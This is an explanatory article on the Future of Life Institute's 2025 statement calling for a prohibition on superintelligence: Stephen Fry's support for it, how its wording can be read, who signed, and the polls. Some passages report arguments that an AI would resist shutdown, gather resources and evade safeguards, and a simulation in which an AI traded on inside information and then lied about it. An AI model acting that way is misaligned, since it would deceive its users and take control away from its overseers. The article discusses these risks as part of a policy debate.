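# Stephen Fry and the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025

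## What does the Superintelligence Statement ask for?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The British actor, writer and broadcaster Stephen Fry was among the first signatories. His comment that superintelligence is "a frontier too far" appears in Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026). The online copy is dated 27 March 2026.

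Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system existed in October 2025, but Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all pursuing one, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), published on the day of the launch. Forecasts of when they might succeed ranged from the late 2020s to much later, and some experts doubted that existing methods would ever produce superintelligence.

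Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up FLI with three colleagues in 2014. It gives research grants and lobbies on AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations. It describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff. People outside the field know it mostly for its open letters, including one on AI safety that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed in 2015. The superintelligence statement continues that work.

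### Thirty words, part by part

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

The prohibition covers development, so a company could not avoid it by building a superintelligence and keeping it in-house. The signatories are concerned that a system might escape its builders' control, and a rule that applied only at release could come too late to prevent that.

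Both conditions must hold. The prohibition would stay if every AI researcher agreed that some design was safe but most voters still refused it, or if the public were eager but researchers were split. Read strictly, "not lifted before" sets only a minimum, since governments could lift the prohibition once both conditions were met but would not have to. The scientific condition is also harder to meet than it first appears. Researchers would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, and a proof that someone *could* build it safely would not settle whether a particular company in a hurry would do so.

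Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the signatories, played down the demand in a comment that Hardin published. He called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell is partly right, since the signatories set conditions for lifting the prohibition and leave other AI alone. But a prohibition with no end date is a moratorium as most people use the word, and safety measures could satisfy only one of the two conditions. Even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain forbidden if the public did not want it. FLI itself used the word "ban" in the headline of its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

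### What FLI left open

FLI did not say who would enforce the prohibition. A national regulator, a treaty body or the courts could do it, and the resulting regimes would be very different. FLI also did not say who would judge whether there is scientific consensus. A survey of published researchers, a vote in a learned society or an expert panel's report might count, and because the field is so divided, the choice could decide the result. Nor is it clear how public buy-in would be established. FLI released a US opinion poll alongside the statement but gave polls no formal role in it, and the wording does not specify whether the relevant public is American or worldwide.

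The most difficult omission is that the statement does not define where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins. Companies train a series of gradually better models, and nobody can say at what point in that series they begin to develop superintelligence. Critics of the statement emphasized this vagueness, while its defenders thought a statement of principle did not need the detail.

Later proposals give a fair idea of how much the thirty words leave to be decided. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, cite the statement and work out what such a prohibition could look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would:

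- forbid any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic in which engineers measure training;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- keep any cluster bigger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, inside monitored facilities;
- restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence by other routes, such as better algorithms.

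By Scher and colleagues' figures, training two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the limit. Under this version, people could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train a new model on the scale of those two. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Someone who read only the statement would probably not guess that it might lead to such a limit, though its wording doesn't rule one out.

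The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would fill the same gaps through British criminal law. A government minister would write the detailed rules, and a person who developed a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament in September 2026, and ControlAI advertises Fry's endorsement of it. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects*.

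### "Essentially all" or "most"

The operative sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but FLI defined it twice elsewhere, in different words. In the preamble above that sentence, FLI describes the companies as trying to build a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the launch defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which omits "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most".

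An AI system might outperform every living mathematician but be unable to run a business, because it is hopeless at negotiating with suppliers or noticing that a good employee is about to quit. Under the preamble's wording, this system would not be superintelligence, so its developer could continue. The phrase "essentially all" allows only small exceptions, and running a business draws on a large part of the thinking people do for a living.

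On the press release's wording, everything depends on what else the system can do. If mathematics is its only strength, it still falls short. But suppose the developer keeps extending it, until it also beats everyone at programming, diagnosis, translation and legal drafting, while its business sense stays as poor as ever. Somebody with a list of a hundred cognitive tasks might now find it ahead on sixty. Sixty is most, so the developer has broken the prohibition. Sixty is nowhere near essentially all, so under the preamble the same developer has done nothing wrong. (There is no agreed list, either, and one with more mathematics on it would give a different count.)

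The preamble's wording should take precedence because it is on the page that people signed, but the looser version spread more widely in the press. Nolan described superintelligence as outperforming "the entirety of humanity at most cognitive tasks", which introduces a second ambiguity, because "all humans" can mean each person individually or everyone working together. A system that outperforms any one mathematician might still do worse than the whole profession. CBS News was looser still in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, which described surpassing humans "at many tasks".

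Lawmakers have still not agreed on a definition of superintelligence. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko preferred a scale from a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into five levels by comparison with human abilities. Under ControlAI's bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, however its abilities compare with those of humans.

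*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, has the widest definition. It includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system could qualify without being better than people at anything, so this definition is much wider than the one FLI's signatories endorsed.

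### The harms, and the point of a public list

In the preamble, FLI says that AI tools may improve health and prosperity, then lists people's concerns about superintelligence. Humans could become economically obsolete and lose power over their own affairs, as well as freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The list also includes risks to national security and possible human extinction.

The difference between these harms helps to explain why there are two conditions. The signatories fear extinction from a system that nobody can control, and a scientific consensus on safety would address that fear. Economic obsolescence could happen without any loss of control, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it could still leave most people without paid work. Whether to accept that is a question more for the public than for computer scientists. FLI does not spell out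 this reasoning, but the demand for public buy-in would be hard to explain without something like it.

In the press release, FLI contrasts the harms with an alternative, controllable AI tools, by which it means AI that solves particular problems in fields such as health, energy and education and stays under human control. Hardin says the demand is meant to redirect AI development and denies that the aim is to slow it down. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, reads it in the same narrow way in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. On his reading, anyone working on something that might plausibly become a superintelligence should stop, and everyone else may continue.

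The statement's purpose, given in the last sentence of its preamble, is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". In philosophy and game theory, people have common knowledge of a shared view when they each know that the others hold it and know that the others know this too. Common knowledge can change what people do even if nobody changes their mind. A researcher who thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet because they assume their colleagues disagree, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can correct that assumption, because everyone on it can read the other names and knows that the others can read theirs.

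The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but its preamble gives a milder aim, which is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. Someone can oppose a rush without supporting a prohibition, so the signatories went further than that aim required. A famous signatory helps spread this knowledge, regardless of expertise, because more people will hear that they signed. Zvi Mowshowitz considered the common knowledge the main point and thought it did not yet require anyone to propose a concrete policy.

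### Two texts from 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for something much more concrete two and a half years earlier. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

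People immediately asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold. The 2025 statement has no such threshold for an inspector to check. It may last longer for that reason, because developers get more ability out of the same amount of computation every year, and a threshold that separates strong systems from weak ones now will not do so for long.

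The labs did not pause, although that was the one thing the letter had asked them to do immediately. A year later, FLI's co-founder Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investment in the infrastructure for training still larger systems. Aguirre could point to other developments that year, including a US executive order on AI and the first global AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

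On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement, reproduced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter's signatories, they did not ask for a halt, nor did they ask for any law. This is probably why the heads of the companies building the technology felt able to sign, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

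FLI seems to have learned from that sentence. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center for AI Safety explained in its preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that "The succinct statement below aims to overcome this obstacle". FLI's 2025 explanation of its purpose starts with the same six words, but its statement adds a demand. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* similarly says that the Center's sentence was meant to establish agreement about risk, the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the 2025 statement expresses a consensus while also calling for action.

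thezvi likewise places the new text between the other two, and had refused to sign the pause letter but signed both of the short statements. "Between" is right for the amount of detail. On duration the 2025 statement goes beyond both, since the pause letter asked for six months at the least and the prohibition could last for decades. How soon it would bind anyone is another matter. The pause letter was aimed at the next large training run of a few known companies, whereas the prohibition touches nobody until somebody's work counts as developing superintelligence.

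Politicians have sometimes grouped the two requests together. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both the pause letter and the statement in a draft bill for a moratorium on building AI data centers, although neither document includes that request.

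## What did Stephen Fry say, and how does it fit his other views on AI?

Fry's known comment on the statement is two sentences long. Hardin placed it second in FLI's press release, after one from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fry said there is "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence to get the most from AI, and called it "unknowable and highly risky" and "a frontier too far". He added that it would "by definition" result in a power we could "neither understand nor control".

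Short as it is, the comment contains an argument:

1. People can get the most from AI without superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence would, by definition, escape our understanding and control.
3. So there is no need to pursue it.

The first step alone would only make superintelligence a luxury. People don't usually want to prohibit something just because they could manage without it, so the second step has to supply the reason for a prohibition.

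### "By definition"

Taken literally, the second step is wrong. FLI defined superintelligence by ability, which leaves open who would control it. So did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term familiar. His definition, quoted in Wilks (2019), is about outperforming the best human minds across many general domains. A chess program beats every human at chess, and its owner can still switch it off. Chess is only one task, but the example shows that a system can outperform people and still be under their control.

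Wilks lists three attributes that Bostrom gives to superintelligence: speed, collectivity and quality. If a machine reasoned much like a good engineer but ten thousand times faster, a person could follow any one step of its work but wouldn't have time to follow all of it. If its advantage were the quality of its thinking, we might not understand even the individual steps. Fry's "neither understand" fits the second machine much better than the first.

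His wording also does not fit well with the statement he signed. The first of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition is that scientists agree superintelligence will be built controllably. If superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, that condition could never be met and the prohibition would be permanent. Bengio, in the same press release, talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Fry may well want a permanent prohibition, judging by his phrase "a frontier too far", but FLI did not ask for one.

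Fry is nearly right under the definition in ControlAI's British bill, which is based on whether a system could escape the state's control, but that bill came almost a year after his comment.

It is fairer to read Fry as predicting that anything so much more capable than people would very probably escape their control. There is a serious case for that, and a good short version appears in a video Fry narrated in 2024, summarised in Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024). In the video, Stuart Russell explains that the worry is machines' competence, whether or not they are conscious, because they may act pre-emptively to make sure they achieve the objective people gave them.

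A company might give an AI system the job of raising an investment fund's returns. If somebody switches the system off, the returns stop rising, so a system able to work that out has a reason to prevent it, even without malice or fear of death. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems, because these would help with almost any job. A weak system that tries this gets caught. But a superintelligence would be better than any of its overseers at programming, planning and persuasion, and so presumably better at getting round safeguards than they are at designing them. People would, by definition, lose the advantage they have today of being cleverer than the machine in at least some of the ways that matter.

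The weak point is the assumption that the system would pursue its objective so stubbornly. If developers knew how to build one that reliably accepted correction, its abilities would be much less frightening. The video offers some evidence that this is difficult. In a simulation, an AI managing investments traded on inside information and then lied about it. This shows that a model can deceive its users under pressure, but not that a far more capable one would do so or that nobody could train it out of the behavior.

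A second argument relies on selection. Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory, says in the video that when AI systems compete, those with more sense of self-preservation will win. Dan Hendrycks has developed this into a general argument that natural selection will give AI the drives of evolved creatures, including dominance and the hoarding of resources. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines his argument. It seems weaker than Russell's, because developers choose which systems to keep, and people bred tame dogs from wolves by making the same kind of choice. It is stronger if companies are competing so hard that they keep whatever performs best, regardless of anything else.

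Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk against the idea, sets out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs and opens with the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They calculated that it would not, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, whether to show that it would be safe or that it would be dangerous. Fry's word "unknowable" describes this better than "by definition" does, and it is enough for his argument, because not knowing whether people could control a superintelligence is already a reason not to build one yet.

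### Could people do without it?

Fry's phrase "to get the most" is strong, because a superintelligence that people could control would presumably find cures faster than anything less capable, and people would then get more from AI with it than without it. So the first step of his argument depends on the second, since he can leave out the benefits of superintelligence only if nobody could safely get them.

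Even then, his position depends on lesser systems being good enough, and on developers being able to improve them without ending up at superintelligence anyway. The first condition is plausible, because AI that merely matched people could already take over dangerous jobs and drudgery. The case for going further therefore has to rest on what only a superintelligence could do, which is hard to know in advance. The second condition is more doubtful. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is plainly a tool, but a patient might get more from a system that could run a whole drug programme. That system would have to read the literature, design the trials, manage the staff and argue with the regulator, and so would be doing a large share of all cognitive tasks.

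In the video, Fry reads out Bostrom's argument that stopping AI development could be a mistake, because some other disaster that AI would have prevented might wipe us out. Fry could answer that ordinary AI might prevent it just as well, depending on the disaster. The policy writer Dean Ball raised a different objection, that people could thrive alongside systems more capable than themselves.

### An enthusiast who had been wrong before

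Fry loves gadgets. In his old *Guardian* column, "Dork Talk", he claimed to have owned the second Macintosh sold in Europe, after Douglas Adams. But Fry (2017) began a lecture at the Hay Festival by saying that he was "no computer scientist, coder or programmer". According to the BBC's *Hay Festival 2017* (2017), he then complained that politicians had been too slow to react to AI, and told people to prepare or face the worst that science fiction had predicted.

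Fry gave a fuller account at the CogX technology festival in September 2023. In *Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good* (Fry, 2023), he recalled that in the 1990s he had expected the internet to dissolve borders and hatreds. By 2016 he thought that view "criminally naive", and he wondered whether he could be foolish enough to believe in a technology a second time. He then played a clip of his voice narrating a documentary about the Dutch resistance and told the audience he had never said a word of it. Someone had used his readings of the seven Harry Potter books to build a copy of his voice without his knowledge or permission. He said the copy could read out anything, including a call to storm parliament.

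All of this is about what people do with AI. Fry had a low opinion of the technology itself at that point. He called chatbots advanced autocorrect and "stochastic parrots", a phrase he borrowed from the linguist Emily Bender, though he also warned against judging any technology by its present state. He wanted rules like those for motoring, such as driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. Such rules govern something that people continue to make and use, so they differ in kind from a prohibition on development.

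He also said that China was building AI that would put the Communist Party above the individual. He thought Western countries would be choosing weaker weapons than China if they limited their own systems to protect their citizens' freedom, but giving up the values they meant to defend if they didn't. He doubted that Western guardrails would have any effect abroad. By the same reasoning, the statement's proposed prohibition on superintelligence would have to bind China as well.

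Fry ended that talk with the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for mankind against the orders of Zeus. Zeus feared that people with fire would one day unseat him. Fry said we now have to decide whether to be Prometheus or Zeus towards our own machines, and that "There's no right answer". Two years later, by signing the statement, he seemed to side with Zeus. But the two choices are not quite the same, because fire in Fry's telling stands for self-consciousness, while FLI's signatories worry about ability, and a machine could outperform everyone without being aware of anything.

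### Greed and the three Cs

The "70% risk" in the title of the 2024 video should not be treated as Fry's own estimate. Open Culture presents the video's argument as his and names no scriptwriter, but Fry often works as a narrator, and the words he reads may not be his own. He has also read aloud the musician Nick Cave's letter about ChatGPT, for example. The video does show that by July 2024 he had encountered the argument about loss of control in some detail. Its script was also more cautious than his later comment, since he read out that we don't know whether we could keep control of a superintelligence.

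Fry next spoke at length in his own words in a lecture at King's College London on 12 September 2024, with a different emphasis. TidBITS's *AI* quotes the central passage, in which he said that machines are capable of bias and hallucination on their own, but that "a greater and more urgent problem" is their misuse by the "three Cs" of countries, corporations and criminals. He thought greed united all three. "We are the danger," he said. He backed philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that governments should control AI as they control money, and according to Roar News' *He's A National Treasure* he wanted this done just as strictly and across borders. He also called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "the worst polluters in human history".

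This lecture is consistent with Fry's comment of October 2025. In the lecture, he ranked machine faults below misuse, but he meant the ordinary defects of existing systems, such as bias and made-up facts, not the loss of control of a superintelligence. He was also concerned about where the machines were heading. In a passage that Bownds (2024) reproduces in *AI*, he warned that they would soon feign empathy as convincingly as psychopaths do, and said that we are already noticing natural selection "at work with machines".

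The lecture also helps to explain why he would sign a public statement. King's College London's *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024) reports him saying that corporations are "more interested in developing the capabilities of AI than its safety". He called for pressure on leaders from every side, including the judiciary, unions, students and pensioners. He closed with a line from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons, "remember your humanity and forget the rest". Like the Superintelligence Statement, the manifesto was a short text in which famous people warned that a technology might end the human race.

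### The months before he signed

By the summer of 2025 Fry was more impressed by AI. In *Stephen Fry*, an interview with Steinbauer-Lewis in the June/July issue of *Philosophy Now*, he described mentioning a friend's funeral to a language model. It said it was sorry. When he asked whether it really was, it answered that of course it wasn't, but that this was the right thing to say. Fry pointed out that people say "sorry" by formula too, and this led to one of the "extraordinary philosophical discussions" that he finds these models good at. He had still never read a good joke by one. He said that AI "will never be this primitive again" and that "cars are nothing to what AI will be", comparing it to Karl Benz's first car, which gave no hint of motorways and commuting.

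Fry discussed China again on a podcast that July, according to Humanists UK's *Stephen Fry warns of ethical crisis in AI in final episode* (2025). He said that Western developers may train their models to treat all human lives as equal, but that Russia and China have AI with a different ethical framework. He compared the internet to a single ocean, in which dye poured in at one place ends up everywhere, and said that equality "may have to be fought for". He also praised uncertainty and said that people who are certain nearly always get us into trouble. Three months later, though, he expressed certainty about superintelligence by saying what it would be "by definition".

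Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, the month before the statement. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everybody on Earth, so governments must stop its development everywhere. Fry called it the most important book he had read for years and said he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it.

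People can endorse a book without agreeing with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, recommended the same book while saying that he was sceptical that AI would lead to human extinction. Fry expressed no such reservation. He wrote that the authors were waking humanity "as we sleepwalk into disaster" and that they explained the subject better than any of the scores of books he had waded through. He did not say that he expected everyone to die, but his praise strongly suggests that he does not think the thesis is mistaken.

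The book's thesis would also resolve Fry's difficulty with China, though he has not spelled this out. If whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it, it does not matter whose values they tried to give it, and neither side gains by building it first. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called the competition to build smarter-than-human machines "a suicide race" in his own endorsement. Rival values would still be a problem for ordinary AI, which people can control and therefore misuse, so Fry could hold both worries at once.

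### Since October 2025

He does seem to hold both. In March 2026, five months after the statement, he gave an interview to *Newsweek*. In the magazine's summary, Newsweek's *AI Impact*, he returned to the three Cs and to Dennett's warning about "counterfeit people", machines that imitate humans well enough to destroy trust online. He asked for transparency and accountability, and for a public willing to challenge the institutions that shape AI. The summary doesn't mention superintelligence, perhaps partly because the interviewer was Marcus Weldon, who had also held a conversation with Fry at King's in 2024. The phrase *Newsweek* picked out, that AI is "thrilling and chilling", was already eighteen months old and appears in the notice for the King's lecture, King's College London's *AI*.

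Two months later, in *Interview with Sir Stephen Fry on AI and the future of Creativity*, the arts movement Intentism asked him about authorship and whether a machine without consciousness could make profound work. He has said little in public about losing control of AI, perhaps partly because interviewers tend to ask an actor and writer about art and language.

The measures Fry has endorsed are more drastic than most of what he has said. His lectures on greed and misuse would support strict regulation of AI companies, but someone could agree with them entirely without wanting to prohibit anything. Yet he signed the statement, and he backs ControlAI's bill to make developing a superintelligence a crime.

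## Who else signed, and what does the breadth of support show?

Fry signed in mixed company. FLI had gone looking for people who rarely agree with one another, and the names it put first on 22 October 2025 included both Barack Obama's national security adviser and Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The best-known scientists were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work that led to today's AI. Stuart Russell signed as well, and so did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing. The other prominent signatories came from all over public life:

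- **National security:** Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, the former national security adviser.
- **The American right:** Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.
- **Religion:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.
- **Business:** Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson of Virgin.
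- **Politics:** Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, and seven former members of Congress from both parties.
- **Royalty:** Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.
- **The arts:** the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush, besides Fry.

Hardin also counted five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. Including Fihn is generous, because the 2017 Peace Prize went to the campaign against nuclear weapons that she led and not to her. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute counted eight laureates.

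The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, which is probably right. FLI worked to achieve that breadth. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, describes the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

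### The companies

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, according to the Future of Life Institute, which did not say how many. It also named Emad Mostaque, former head of Stability AI, which is known for image generation, and Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who also signed, cites Zhang's signature as evidence against the idea that regulating AI means losing a race to China. But Zhang's signature doesn't bind his company or his government.

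None of the people who run the leading American AI companies seems to have signed. FLI's press release and newsletter don't include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg among the prominent signatories, and FLI would very likely have named them if they had signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but hadn't expected them to sign. He said he felt for them, because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom".

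In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned about extinction but did not ask for a halt. So did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI; Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief; and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both then at OpenAI. Mostaque is the only chief executive of an AI developer on that list whom FLI also names as a signatory of the superintelligence statement, and by 2025 he had left the company he signed for in 2023.

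In September 2026, some of the chief executives who had not signed moved closer to the statement's position. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei had published a long essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had agreed with him on social media. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the turnaround took nine hours.

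Asking for a slower pace is still asking for much less than FLI does. Amodei wants research on risks to keep up with research on capabilities, and he wrote that "Progress will still seem fast". A company could follow his advice and still reach superintelligence, a few years later than planned. Its rivals would also have to slow down, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Tegmark had described much the same trap a year earlier.

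### How many people signed?

The list grew quickly. In the press release, Hardin mentioned "hundreds of others" besides the famous names, and by the evening of the launch the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures. thezvi found 32,214 when he wrote about the statement soon afterwards, and the total was almost 65,000 by the end of October.

The Future of Life Institute's later signature counts conflict. In mid-2026 it gave 71,390 on the statement's website, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō, but 134,015 in the list of open letters on its main website. The smaller number is only about a tenth above the October total, so it may be a count from November 2025 that was never updated. Signature counts rarely fall, so 134,015 is more likely to be the current figure, but this is a guess.

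PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on* pointed out that anyone could sign by filling in a form. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses on its open letters, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. Those checks help establish that the signatories are real people, but not that they are typical. Even if all 134,015 were American adults, they would be about one in 2,000 of the country's adults.

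### One demand, several reasons

Many of the well-known signatories added a comment, and Hardin published a selection. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization". Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, writes about dignity, justice and inequality, and fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity".

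Gordon-Levitt has a different complaint. He asks whether AI needs to imitate humans, groom children, get everyone hooked on slop and make fortunes from advertising, and he claims that this is what the big companies mean by "Superintelligence". FLI means something else by the word. A chatbot that flatters teenagers and shows them adverts is ordinary AI, which the prohibition he endorsed would leave on the market, so consumer protection law would do more to address his complaint.

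Labenz signed for a narrower reason. He opposes a *rush* to superintelligence, especially one in which AI systems improve themselves, but is "more passionate than ever about AI doctors". According to thezvi, Nate Soares, whose book Fry had praised, told his readers that he would have written a different statement but didn't want to quarrel over small differences.

These differences would start to matter if the first condition were met and researchers agreed on a safe design. Bengio, who talks about how to advance safely toward superintelligence, might be ready to go ahead. Moore might not, since a safety proof wouldn't resolve a moral objection, and Robinson would presumably want to know who would benefit. The demand for public buy-in keeps them together for now, because each can hope that the public will refuse for his or her own reason.

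They do all contrast useful tools with superintelligence. Harari and Moore both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Moore and Gordon-Levitt both want AI that can "help cure diseases". The wording is similar enough that FLI may have supplied some of it, though people who had all just read the same short preamble might also sound alike.

Tegmark said support was broad because the worry had spread. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," he told O'Brien, but now the criticism had "gone very mainstream". He hoped to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in.

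### The poll, and the claim about 95%

FLI also released a poll, because a list of people who chose to sign can't show what the public wants. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the wording of the statement's preamble. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI at the level of human experts. After rating a list of benefits and a list of risks, they gave their view on whether and how companies should develop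 it. They answered the same questions about expert-level AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people who would accept development under current conditions count as "bought in":

| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 57% | 64% |
| – never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| – only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
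| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |
| – develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

(The 34% is what remains of the 64% after taking out those who said "never".)

Of the three figures FLI publicized, the 64% is in the first row of the table. The 73% is the share who, in a separate question, supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, which 12% opposed. The remaining figure, 5%, is the share who wanted development as quickly as possible. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this group as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

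Tegmark then announced in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the defensible number is 64%. He got 95% by subtracting the 5% from everybody. That includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous and a few per cent who were apparently unsure. It also includes another 11% who thought companies should develop superhuman AI through "normal business processes", which in this industry means a race, as Tegmark himself keeps pointing out.

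Even the 5% figure depends on how the question is asked. When Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several approaches separately, 39% of those who knew least about AI supported "unrestricted development". That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone would be nearly 6% of all respondents. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Respondents also supported conflicting approaches. While 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe, even more supported regulating it like ordinary software, which can be developed without first being proved safe.

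FLI also concludes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards, but that conclusion needs some care. Among high scorers on a knowledge test, 72% were not in favor of superhuman AI, against 49% of low scorers. The test, however, included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" was the right answer to both, so people already worried about AI would tend to score well.

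Other pollsters have found strong support for caution and less for stopping. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, two in ten registered voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That is four times FLI's 5%, and the mention of China probably explains much of the difference. The most useful independent comparison is *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September 2026. Given four options, 30% of Americans chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow it down. The poll came in a month full of warnings about rogue AI, and 73% said they were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival.

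Fewer people seem to support a ban when they are offered a middle course. In June 2026, voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%, according to *The AI Safety Majority* from the AI Policy Institute, which is itself worried about advanced AI.

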